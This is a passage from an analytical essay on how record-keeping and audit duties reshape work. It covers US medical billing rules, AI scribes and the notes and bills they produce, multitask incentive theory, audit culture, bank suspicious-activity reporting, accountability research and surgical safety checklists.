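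But nobody has shown that trainees' reasoning suffers in this way. Frayha raises the possibility only as a question. The novice in the laboratory study collected nearly every relevant fact and still pursued wrong diagnoses. Her case fits the worry, but she might also have gone wrong if she had worked on paper.

In the most relevant experiment Frayha describes, medical students took a lesson in writing notes and used a shorter template that filled in very little data automatically, so they had to enter the relevant examination and laboratory findings themselves. Their notes were 35% shorter than those of a control group and took less time to write, and reviewers rated them as more accurate, organised and comprehensible. This shows that students can write better notes when they have to select what goes in, but not how much of the improvement came from the lesson, or whether the students also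 became better at diagnosis. Frayha suggests removing templates altogether and challenging students and doctors to write the shortest note that still conveys the essentials. Testing their diagnoses afterwards would help show whether writing this way also affects their reasoning.

### Was it the rules or something else?

Poor screen design can distort clinicians' judgment even when no billing rule is involved. At one hospital, the drug-ordering system displayed doses according to what the pharmacy had in stock. If the normal dose was 20 or 30 milligrams but the pharmacy stocked 10-milligram units, the screen showed 10, and clinicians took this for the minimum dose. In a separate experiment, 12 nurses programmed simulated pain-medication pumps. They made 20 errors with the original screens and 10 on the same task with screens that researchers had simplified. Miller and colleagues also report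 that research has linked the usability of electronic records directly to diagnostic error.

However, design depends partly on the rules. Evaluators of one mental health record system found that its forms emphasised complete data for administrative purposes over communication between clinicians. At the teaching hospital described earlier, a surgeon built the standard templates partly to meet financial and legal requirements. Rules may therefore affect reasoning mainly through the screens that organisations build to satisfy them. If so, the same requirement could do much more damage in one hospital than in another.

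The effects of workload and patient complexity are harder to separate from those of the rules. *Changes In Primary Care Physicians' Electronic Health Record Patterns* compared 772 physicians who had cut their monthly visits by at least 10% with 16,477 who had not. A year later, the first group's visits had fallen by 32.6% relative to the comparison group, but their time in the record had fallen by only 21.2%, and their time in it per visit had risen by 21.3%. They also received more messages per visit, and their patients had become more complex. Hours in the record are therefore a poor measure of the burden of rules alone, and a lighter schedule may free less time than expected.

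Experience also matters. In *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians*, ten residents and six experienced physicians each saw two simulated patients by video, one with a past medical history to consult and one without. In the case with a history, the two groups spent similar shares of the visit on the computer (a median of 42% for residents and 38% for experienced physicians), but the experienced physicians scored 12.5 for patient-centredness and the residents 6. Both groups scored higher in the case without a history, at 21 and 16.5, and spent less time on the computer. But the two patients had different problems, so the record may not explain these differences between the cases. The exact scores also deserve little weight because there were only 16 participants.

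Training may explain some of the disagreement among doctors about whether records help or hinder them. *Physicians' Perspectives on a Multi-Dimensional Model* (Alanazi, Almutib and Aldosari, 2023) surveyed 351 physicians in Saudi Arabia about the role of electronic records in diagnosis. Support for clinical reasoning was rated highest of the six roles, at 4.22 out of 5, and physicians with formal training in the system were more positive about it than others. Doctors can be wrong about what improves their own thinking, but that is equally true of the clinicians at the children's hospital, who said the opposite.

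### What notes can reveal about reasoning

There is good reason to expect structured records to help with diagnosis. A doctor cannot consider a drug reaction or an old illness that nobody recorded, and the diabetes clinic's electronic records contained more of the information relevant to possible diagnoses. *Use of computer-based records, completeness of documentation* (1999) tried to measure the benefit more directly. Four experienced internists assessed 50 notes about patients with chronic diseases, some from electronic records and some from paper. They rated the completeness of the lists of patients' problems at 1.79 out of 2 in the electronic notes and 0.93 in the paper ones.

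The panel also judged whether each plan took account of relevant facts about the patient and whether the documented decisions were appropriate. Both questions are about reasoning, but the panel had to answer them from the notes. A physician who considered a patient's weak kidneys when choosing a drug but didn't write that down would look the same as one who forgot about them. So electronic prompts could raise the score by improving the physician's reasoning or by improving only the notes.

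Doubt is especially hard to detect in a note. According to Miller and colleagues, reviewers can identify diagnostic uncertainty in notes with moderate reliability, either directly, from question marks and words such as "probably", or indirectly, for example from several diagnostic tests ordered at once. A template with no place for doubt removes the direct signs, so a reader cannot tell whether the doctor was sure or had to choose from a list of definite diagnoses.

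Measures of the care that patients received avoid part of this problem, but they are crude. American Medical News (2007) reported on more than 50,000 patient records from over 2,500 practices. Practices with and without electronic records did not differ significantly on 14 of 17 quality measures. This makes a large general effect on routine care, good or bad, less likely. It is weak evidence about difficult diagnoses, where a change in reasoning would matter most.

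Researchers have shown directly that the structure of a record can influence a doctor's questions, and one physician continued to organise cases the same way for a short time on paper. They have also shown that documentation displaces the search for information, using a stronger design but testing only a single task. The claim that American billing rules changed how doctors reason goes beyond this evidence and rests mostly on changes in notes and clinicians' accounts of their own thinking. It is plausible for trainees who learned to take histories while those rules were in force, but nobody has compared their diagnoses with those of similar trainees who learned without them.

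## What happened when the rules were relaxed, and when software took over the writing?

Two changes help show whether doctors' documentation habits are reversible. In January 2021, Medicare stopped counting the documented history and examination when it set the payment for an office visit, but doctors still had to write the notes. Over the next few years, many clinics adopted AI scribes, which record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft a note for the doctor to edit and sign. The scribes took over much of the writing, but the remaining documentation requirements stayed in place.

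### Billing changed faster than notes

Since 2021, doctors have earned nothing extra for documenting a complete review of systems at an office visit. Doctors who bill by time instead of by the complexity of the decision can count the minutes they spend reading earlier notes and writing the new one, according to *Outpatient Visit Current Procedural Terminology Code Level Selection Trends in Hand Surgery*.

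Nate Apathy and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania studied 303,547 doctors and other clinicians at 389 organisations that used Epic's software, from September 2020 to April 2021. Within four months of the new billing rule, clinicians were billing more visits at levels 4 and 5 and fewer at level 3. But Medical Xpress' *New AMA billing guidelines may not yet ease burden of EHR time* (2022) reports no overall change in the length of their notes or their time in the record. The shift in billing suggests that practices knew about the rule, so ignorance of it is unlikely to be the main reason the notes stayed the same length.

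Old habits might take longer than four months to change, so Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Electronic Health Record Use*, followed 18,392 physicians at 196 organisations until the end of 2021. These organisations used a rival system, Cerner. The table shows how long physicians in four specialties spent on documentation per visit in late 2020, and how that time had changed by early and late 2021.

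| Specialty | Late 2020 | Change by early 2021 | Change by late 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family medicine | 5.7 minutes | +4.8 seconds | −13.8 seconds |
| Internal medicine | 6.0 minutes | no significant change | −16.2 seconds |
| Cardiology | 4.4 minutes | no significant change | −12.6 seconds |
| Orthopaedics | 2.5 minutes | no significant change | −6.6 seconds |

After a year, physicians were saving 4% to 5% of their documentation time. CMS had predicted that they would save 19 seconds per visit, but none of the four specialties saved that much. A family doctor with 48 visits a week saved about 11 minutes a week.

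The rule may not have caused even this fall in documentation time, which was already falling slightly before 2021. It also fell by about the same percentage in orthopaedics as in family medicine, although family medicine bills many more visits of this kind. If the rule were the cause, the fall should have been larger in family medicine.

Epic's own researchers studied a longer period in *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’* (Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 1.7 billion notes by 166,318 outpatient clinicians. Between May 2020 and April 2023 the average note grew by 8.1%, from 4,628 characters to 5,002, while the time spent writing it fell by 11.1%, from 5.4 minutes to 4.8. Nearly 90% of clinicians spent less time on each note, but only about 40% wrote shorter ones.

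Some clinicians would shorten their notes over any three years, by chance or because their patients changed, and Epic gave no earlier figure for comparison, so the 40% doesn't show how many responded to the rule. But the 10% of clinicians who shortened their notes the most included surgeons, psychiatrists, dermatologists and primary care doctors, so shorter notes are evidently possible in very different kinds of practice.

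### Why most notes stayed long

Templates are the best-supported explanation. Bartelt and colleagues found that organisations whose notes became shorter had also reduced copying and the use of tools that insert text from elsewhere in the chart, while clinicians copied more where notes grew. This is only a correlation, but more copying would explain how notes could become both longer and quicker to write. A template designed for the old rules keeps inserting a full examination until somebody redesigns it, and leaving the extra text in is quicker for a busy doctor than deciding what to delete.

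Hospitals also had a reason to keep some old templates, because the counts still applied in emergency departments until 2023. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* says the old standards there encouraged copying and "rote box-checking". Doctors who had learned to write that way might not stop when Medicare changed its rules. New staff may also pick up the habit from their workplace, which would fit the longer notes of later arrivals at the Portland centre.

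Fear of audits and lawsuits probably contributes too, although none of these studies measured how much. The 2021 change did not alter malpractice law or remove the False Claims Act, which penalises false bills to the government. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, a researcher suggests that fear of violating this law may have led doctors to bill for less than they were entitled to. Doctors who are that cautious might well keep a full examination in the note to protect themselves.

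Medicare's new rule for office visits also left other payers' requirements in place. A neurosurgeon interviewed in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had to document a certain number of weeks of physical therapy before an insurer would approve an operation.

Doctors may also have got more relief than the software logs could show. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, surveyed 87 primary care doctors at UCSF Health, an academic medical centre in San Francisco. Of these, 84% said they spent less time and effort on the review of systems, and 41% said the same of the history and examination. But in logs for 64 of the doctors, median documentation time fell by only about a minute per visit, from 31.6 minutes to 30.4. Doctors who reported relief were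 no more likely than others to have saved time according to the logs.

Both results could be right. Keeping track of whether they have covered enough body systems takes doctors' attention, even if typing them takes seconds. Doctors may also have spent the time they saved on other parts of the note. In the same survey, 27% said that the assessment and plan section now took more time and effort, while 5% said it took less. Doctors explain their decisions in this section, and those decisions can now determine the payment, so some of the demand for documentation may have moved there. That could still be an improvement. Among the 56 doctors who also answered a survey in 2020, the average rating of their documentation rose from 5.7 to 6.3 on a scale from 1 (mostly for billing) to 10 (mostly for patient care).

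However, UCSF had trained its doctors in the new rules, and people told that a task is now easier may report that it is. The American Medical Association (AMA), whose coding panel had recommended the changes, paid for the study and employed some of its authors. Together, the evaluations suggest that dropping the requirement gave some doctors relief but did little to shorten the notes their colleagues had to read.

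### What scribes save

AI scribes could in principle do more, because they replace much of the typing. In the first randomised trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) received one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or continued as usual. Over two months, Nabla reduced the time per note by 9.5% relative to the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, doctors with Nabla saved 41 seconds per note, but the control group also became 18 seconds faster.

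These averages include visits in which doctors did not use the scribe. Doctors used Nabla in 30% of visits and DAX in 34%, so the saving may have been larger in the visits where they used a scribe.

In a smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin, 66 clinicians started using an AI scribe in three waves, in random order, and used it for most of their notes. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the scribe saved about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day after excluding extreme values. An apparent reduction in work outside normal hours was no longer significant after a similar exclusion.

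Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes the largest comparison, a non-randomised study of more than 1,800 AI scribe users and 6,770 other clinicians at five US institutions. Scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a 10% reduction, but only 13 fewer minutes a day in the health record overall. Their after-hours work did not change significantly. Human scribes may save more time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a human-scribe programme in two emergency departments that reduced doctors' documentation time by 36%, although the comparison is rough because emergency work is different.

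As in 2021, doctors reported more relief than one would expect from the logs. In the UCLA trial, burnout scores improved by about 7% relative to the control group with either scribe, even though one of them saved no significant time. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%, although Consultant360 notes that professional fulfilment did not increase significantly. The researchers in the five-site study thought the modest time savings they measured were unlikely to explain the reductions in burnout that earlier studies had found. Clinicians interviewed after the Wisconsin trial said they could focus more on the patient and felt less mental strain.

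The size of this benefit is uncertain. Participants knew whether they had a scribe, and enthusiasm for a new tool can affect answers to a wellbeing survey. That problem is worse in studies without a control group, such as *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, in which burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled the available studies and found low-certainty evidence that scribes save time. The two trials are better evidence than the rest, and they support a modest time saving and a probable reduction in strain.

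### Fuller notes and higher bills

Doctors with scribes also bill more. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 doctors at UCSF who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units a week than expected without a scribe. Medicare uses these units to price doctors' work, and at its rates the increase was worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. Adopters saw slightly more patients and billed slightly more per visit. Insurers did not reject more of their claims.

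The UCSF figure works out at about $254 a month, but other estimates vary widely. The five-site study estimated the extra revenue from additional visits at $167 a month per clinician. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) cites a gain of $1,004 a month per clinician at one health system, from a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products. Health systems use the tools differently, and a system with an unusually large gain has more reason to publicise it.

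In public, insurers and hospitals disagree about whether AI scribes raise costs. Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, reports a Blue Cross Blue Shield estimate that AI-assisted coding had added $942 million to costs through 2025, which covers more than scribes. The American Hospital Association (AHA), in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to other causes, including an ageing population. Both organisations have money at stake. In private, insurers and providers seem to disagree less. According to Trang (2026) in STAT News, the Peterson institute's director said that investors, insurers and providers at a closed roundtable all accepted that scribes were increasing coding intensity, meaning the number and level of the codes billed for similar patients.

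It is much less clear whether the extra codes are wrong. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) argue in *Policy brief* that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions or understate how complex a decision was. At one oncology practice they cite, scribes raised the number of documented diagnoses from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. The Wisconsin researchers scored 6,110 notes on how well they supported the diagnoses on the final bill. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.9 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for the others. But the score measures only whether the note agrees with the bill, and as with the earlier templates, both could misdescribe the patient.

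Comparisons of visit coding before and after scribes were adopted can also pick up the effect of the 2021 rule change. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found a shift to higher visit codes at six health systems between 2018 and 2024. Some of that shift would have happened without scribes, because Apathy's team had already found a shift to higher codes in early 2021. The UCSF study avoids this problem by comparing adopters with colleagues over the same weeks, but its doctors chose whether to use a scribe. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) that the overall effect on health spending was uncertain.

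Insurers are already responding. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025, Cigna began automatically reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. They warn of a "coding arms race", in which scribes help doctors justify higher bills and insurers tighten their checks. A doctor whose payment has been cut this way has a new reason to write longer notes. Software that makes documentation easier to produce could therefore lead payers to demand more of it.

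### What clinicians still add to the draft

Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used an AI scribe in routine outpatient care, and showed them examples of edited drafts. Twenty-five said they edited drafts for reasons of coding, legal protection or evidence, and 17 mentioned correcting factual errors. The first category is broad enough to include making a diagnosis sound as uncertain as it is, but many of the examples were plainly about meeting outsiders' requirements.

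An oncology clinician had to document a patient's consent to treatment in far more detail than anyone would say aloud, "just to be able to bill". Another clinician added treatments the patient had been offered but not received, because time spent discussing them can justify a higher payment. A third had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis was wrong.

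This last edit also shows why it can be hard to separate defensive writing from good clinical writing. Several clinicians complained that the scribe turned "possibly" into a firm diagnosis. A doctor who puts "possibly" back protects herself in court and also helps the next doctor by showing that the diagnosis is uncertain. Documenting consent for billing, by contrast, may not help anyone who treats the patient.

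The AI scribe has removed much of the typing, but insurers, courts and hospital coders still expect the record to contain certain information, and the doctor must add whatever the conversation did not supply. Some clinicians now do this during the visit. They told Guo and colleagues that they describe a rash aloud when the patient points to it, narrate each step of an examination, or say "regular rhythm" and "lungs are clear" so that the scribe will include them. This saves editing later, but part of what the patient hears is meant for the software.

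The doctor also has to find the scribe's mistakes. One draft at Irvine listed a spouse's transplant in the patient's history. Such an error can look plausible, and only someone who remembers the visit is likely to notice it. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports concern that these errors could lead to lawsuits. Careful checking uses up some of the time the scribe saved, so a doctor under pressure to see more patients has a reason to skip it.

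### One note for billing and another for colleagues

*An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026) analysed 484 comments from clinicians' forums on Reddit. One commenter proposed "AI-generated notes to appease our billing overlords", with a separate section where doctors could write freely for other doctors. Another expected clinicians to end up using AI to read each other's wordy AI notes.

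The first proposal assumes that a billing record will still be required and tries to keep it from making the clinical record worse. A colleague could read three sentences about what the doctor suspected and why, and ignore the rest. To write those sentences, doctors would still have to choose what to include, which Frayha argued may help them think. One forum user worried about losing this, expecting to "check out" of condensing the patient's words if a scribe took the notes.

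The arrangement would be fairly easy to try, since most electronic records already accept free text, but the two parts could contradict each other. If the billing note listed a confirmed diagnosis and the free text said the doctor doubted it, an auditor or a patient's lawyer could use the discrepancy, and cautious doctors might start writing the free text for auditors and lawyers too. The doctor would also still be responsible for the billing note, so somebody would have to check it against the visit even if no colleague ever read it.

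## How can a duty to record or check work change the work itself?

Most of the evidence so far concerns doctors, and much of it comes from one country's payment system. Researchers in economics, accounting, sociology and psychology have studied how people in other jobs respond when somebody will examine their work, and their explanations fit much of what happened to doctors' notes. People may shift their time to tasks that leave a record, or rearrange the work so that outsiders can audit it. They may report things mainly to protect themselves, or decide differently because they will have to give reasons. A required check can also work as intended and make people notice something they would have missed.

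### Dividing time between the record and the judgment

Economists used to model an employee with a single task, for whom a stronger reward simply meant more effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the employee several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In their model, rewarding one task also draws attention away from the rest. They cite opponents of paying teachers by their students' test scores, who feared that teachers would drill the basic skills that standard tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

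Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes for each AI output and divides them between writing the record (r minutes) and forming her own judgment (j minutes). She values the result at a·ln(r) + b·ln(j), where a and b are how much the record and the judgment matter to her. Because of the logarithms, each extra minute on a task is worth less than the one before. She does best when one more minute would be worth the same on either task, which happens when a/r = b/j. Since r and j add up to ten, she spends r = 10a/(a + b) minutes on the record.

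If a and b are equal, she spends five minutes on each task. Suppose her employer starts auditing the records, and a missing entry can cost her a bonus, so that a doubles. She will spend 6.7 minutes on the record and 3.3 on the judgment. She cares about judgment as much as before but gives it a third less time. To restore five minutes of judgment while keeping the audits, the employer would have to allow 15 minutes per output.

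Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the rewards should be for the other parts that compete with it for time. Sometimes it is best to pay a fixed wage and ignore the measurements. Another remedy is to split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. Software that automatically logs a reviewer's actions would separate the tasks in a similar way, since she would no longer have to choose between logging and thinking.

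Their field evidence is indirect. Electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, when parts of the selling job were hard to measure. That fits the theory, because a firm can pay its own staff a salary and restrict what else they do with their time. But this is evidence about how firms write contracts, and the researchers did not measure where the salespeople's attention went.

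The ten-minute example also assumes that time spent writing is lost to thinking. If a minute of writing helped the reviewer's judgment half as much as a minute of undivided thought, ten minutes of writing would help as much as five minutes of thought. Frayha's argument about short handwritten notes implies that writing them helped in this way. Ticking boxes on a form probably helps very little.

### Making the work auditable

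Auditors can only examine what leaves evidence, so an organisation that expects an audit has a reason to change its work so that it leaves evidence. The accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) made this argument in *The Audit Society*. He holds that organisations increasingly formalised performance to make it auditable, and that audits often harmed organisations by imposing values of their own. According to LSE, Power's university, organisations introduced quantitative measures so that inspectors would have something to inspect.

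When a lecturer talks to a struggling student in the corridor, the conversation leaves no evidence of pastoral care. If inspectors ask for evidence, the university department can introduce scheduled meetings with a form for each. Some students will get more help, and others will lose a conversation they would never have booked. Shore and Wright (2026), in *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, describe something similar from their own experience in British universities, where they felt constant pressure to attend to what auditors measured, such as productivity, at the expense of teaching, research and pastoral care. They also describe schools and charities producing minutes and paper trails for outside auditors. Both are critics of this kind of auditing, and their account does not measure how much teaching was lost.

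This mechanism is harder to reverse than a simple shift of effort. When a reward disappears, an employee can reallocate the ten minutes the next day, but the forms, meetings and compliance posts remain until somebody removes them. For example, templates kept filling American medical notes after Medicare stopped counting examinations. Power's later work suggests that habits remain too. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* treats producing an audit trail every day as something that also shapes people's dispositions, which would help explain why auditing keeps growing despite decades of criticism. The physician who kept organising handwritten notes in the software's order may be a small example. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power presents this model as an answer to critics of the original theory.

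Sociologists use the term reactivity for people changing what they do because someone is measuring it. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes how American universities respond to the annual rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*, with anything from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings. Most educators dislike how the rankings are made but cannot ignore them, because a change in rank affects applications and alumni opinion.

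Espeland and Sauder identify two ways a measure can produce this response. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy. If two schools are equally good but one ranks slightly higher, strong applicants may prefer it, and after a few years it really is better. The other is commensuration, putting different qualities on a single scale. A law school that specialises in evening classes for people with jobs may get no credit for them in its score, so it has less reason to keep them. Self-fulfilling prophecies probably matter less for AI oversight, because applicants and customers rarely see a company's internal logs. Commensuration seems more likely to matter, since an employer can easily reduce varied reviews to the percentage completed on time.

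English child protection shows how such measures can accumulate around skilled work. In the 2000s, social workers began recording cases in the Integrated Children's System, which was built around standard forms and deadlines. Managers could use it to see whether an assessment was finished on time, but not so easily whether the social worker had understood the family. In June 2010 the government asked Eileen Munro to review the whole child protection system, and Munro began by asking why earlier, well-intentioned reforms had brought less improvement than expected. The final report, *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (2011), proposed moving from a system Munro called "over-bureaucratised and focused on compliance" to one that valued professional expertise. Ministers welcomed its recommendation for less regulation, which they said earlier reviews had not made.

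The review was independent, and its diagnosis closely matches Power's theory. But a national review can't separate the effects of the software from those of inspections or staff shortages, or show that social workers made better judgments before the forms were introduced. The earlier reforms had responded to real failures, including cases where agencies did not share what they knew about a child.

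### Reports written for fear of a fine

American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000 to the government, but a criminal who knows this can make several smaller deposits instead. Since 1996, banks have therefore also had to report transactions that they judge to be suspicious. They send these suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

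Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built the first formal model of how banks report suspected money laundering and showed how more reports can contain less information. In the model, a bank pays a fine if the government prosecutes a case of money laundering that the bank failed to report, but pays no fine for reporting an honest customer. The bank also cannot fit everything it knows into a short report, so the government learns little beyond the fact that the bank filed one.

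If a bank handles 1,000 transactions, ten of which are money laundering, and judges 90% of each kind correctly, it will suspect nine of the ten criminal transactions and 99 of the 990 legitimate ones. If it reports only these 108, one report in 12 concerns a crime. If it reports all 1,000, one in 100 does, the same rate investigators would get by picking transactions at random.

The size of the fine determines whether the bank reports every transaction. Among the 892 transactions that look innocent, one is money laundering. Suppose a report costs $50 to file, and the government would uncover a tenth of the laundering that banks don't report. The bank then has one chance in 8,920 of being fined for any innocent-looking transaction it doesn't report. Once the fine exceeds $446,000, reporting everything is cheaper than risking the fine. In the model, a fine this high reduces prosecutions to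 the level expected if the bank reported nothing. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, so that the bank would also pay for false alarms.

American data fit the theory. Fines and restitution payments for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and AmSouth Bank later paid $50 million for failing to report. The number of reports that banks and similar institutions filed each year grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. In 2005 FinCEN worried that institutions had become convinced that filing more reports was the way to avoid trouble, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

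Takáts said only that this evidence was consistent with the model, and prosecutions may have fallen for other reasons. The figures also count only cases where money laundering was the most serious offence, so they might leave out a case where a report helped convict a drug dealer of trafficking. FinCEN's warning is more direct evidence of defensive reporting, though it doesn't show how common the practice was.

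European evidence suggests that the problem is avoidable. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that reports had increased and become less informative in most countries, but that Dutch reports had become fewer and better. They attributed the difference to legal institutions and legal culture. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions*, used data on inspections of Italian banks, the reports banks filed before and after them, and what investigators did with those reports. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, and the increase included reports that proved useful to investigators. The study also found some evidence that the banks had become better at screening.

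This is stronger evidence than the American trends because it follows individual banks and measures the quality of their reports. It doesn't refute Takáts, whose model also predicts that moderate pressure improves reporting. An inspector can also examine how a bank looks for suspicious activity, while a bank fined for a missed case learns only that it should have filed a report.

Banks also came to document more than the law required. In October 2000 FinCEN suggested that they report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, people read this as an obligation to separately review each customer a bank had reported. FinCEN (2025) explained that no such obligation existed, and that banks did not have to document a decision not to file a report either. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* says that a Treasury official had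 acknowledged banks' complaints about the increasingly onerous records expected of them. The hospital staff who insisted on documentation that no rule required had made a similar mistake, which is natural when spending a few minutes on an extra record might avoid a fine.

Regulators have begun to respond. Italian instructions that took effect in July 2026 emphasize the quality of reports over their number and explain how banks will get feedback on the results, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm. In the United States, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reports a debate about whether FinCEN's proposed overhaul would make supervision smarter or merely weaker.

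### Having to justify a decision

The mechanisms so far could change how much time a person's judgment gets, or what the person reports, without changing the judgment itself. Psychologists have also tested whether expecting to justify a decision changes the decision. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability sometimes reduces people's biases, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes them worse. It was most likely to improve thinking when people knew about it before they formed an opinion, and when they expected to answer to a well-informed audience that cared about accuracy and whose views they did not know. People who knew what the audience wanted tended to move toward it, and people who had already committed to a choice tended to look for ways to defend it.

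The effect also depends on what people must answer for. Under process accountability they must explain how they reached a decision, and under outcome accountability they answer only for how it turned out. A doctor who made a reasonable diagnosis that proved wrong would do well under the first and badly under the second. Lerner and Tetlock's review favoured process accountability, because people who answer only for results may become anxious and defend a failing decision. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock later qualified this in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, arguing that the experiments had gaps, especially about the relationships between the people involved. For example, an employee might take a request for reasons as help from one manager and as distrust from another.

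In one forecasting experiment, people who had to explain their methods shared knowledge more effectively, which made others' forecasts more accurate. But forecasters who were accountable for both their methods and their results were more accurate than those accountable for their methods alone. Many people who review AI output can't be held accountable for results, because they may learn the outcome of a decision months later or never. Auditors can then judge only the process, or the part of it that the reviewers wrote down.

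Working professionals also differ from the students in many laboratory studies. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could push them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists other studies in which accountability had harmful effects, including more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

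Putting a judgment into words may also damage it, even without an audience to please. In experiments that the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler published in 1990, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber's face were worse at picking him out of a line-up. More than 20 laboratories repeated the experiment in a joint study published in 2014 and found that describing the face shortly before the line-up reduced correct identifications by about 16 percentage points. The reduction was about four points when people described the face straight after the video and then had to wait for the line-up.

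The effect is therefore real, but it depends heavily on timing. Faces are also an extreme case. Polanyi used them as his example of tacit knowledge, but a radiologist or loan officer can usually give at least some of the reasons for a decision. Describing a face also differs from defending a choice. The experiments support a narrow worry that a reviewer who must write a description before deciding may rely too much on features that are easy to name.

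### When a required check helps

A checklist can keep a team from forgetting a step everyone knows how to do. The World Health Organization (WHO) tested this with a 19-item surgical checklist. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity, asking about allergies and making sure everyone has been introduced by name and role.

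Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and saw deaths fall by almost half (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). Health systems around the world adopted the checklist, and Ontario, Canada, required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues then compared operations in Ontario before and after each hospital adopted a checklist (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014).

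| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |

The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect like the one in the WHO study. Its results are compatible with no reduction in the odds of death, or with a reduction of up to about a fifth. A separate study of children's operations in Ontario found no improvement either.

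One explanation is that many Ontario teams completed the form without properly doing the check. From July 2010, hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations, but they were reporting on themselves. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted such figures in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist mandatory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, though staff may have skipped it most often in emergencies, when patients were already more likely to die. In HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, Urbach suggests that a mandatory checklist may not work as well as one that hospitals choose for themselves.

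The WHO hospitals had more support. Each had a local project leader and the backing of its management. The researchers told these leaders where their hospital's care was deficient, helped with training and visited every site. They also measured the work itself. Patients received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked, such as antibiotics at the right time, in 34.2% of operations before the checklist and 56.7% after. This is good evidence that the teams changed their practice as well as what they reported. Ontario's public figures showed only how often hospitals reported using the checklist.

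But some of the Ontario evidence counts against this explanation. The province did not require team training, yet 97 of the 101 hospitals used an educational programme or another special measure to introduce the checklist. Hospitals that adopted it early, and were presumably keener, did no better than the rest.

The first study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, and staff may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were interested. Urbach and colleagues pointed out that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them, and that nobody had yet tested the checklist in a randomised trial. There was also less for a checklist to prevent in Ontario, where about 60% of the operations were day cases and a fifth were on the eye. Poor implementation is a plausible reason for Ontario's result, but the comparison cannot show that it was the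 main one.

### What separates the good cases from the bad

These cases differ in too many ways for any one comparison to isolate the reason why some checks help. Still, a few conditions recur.

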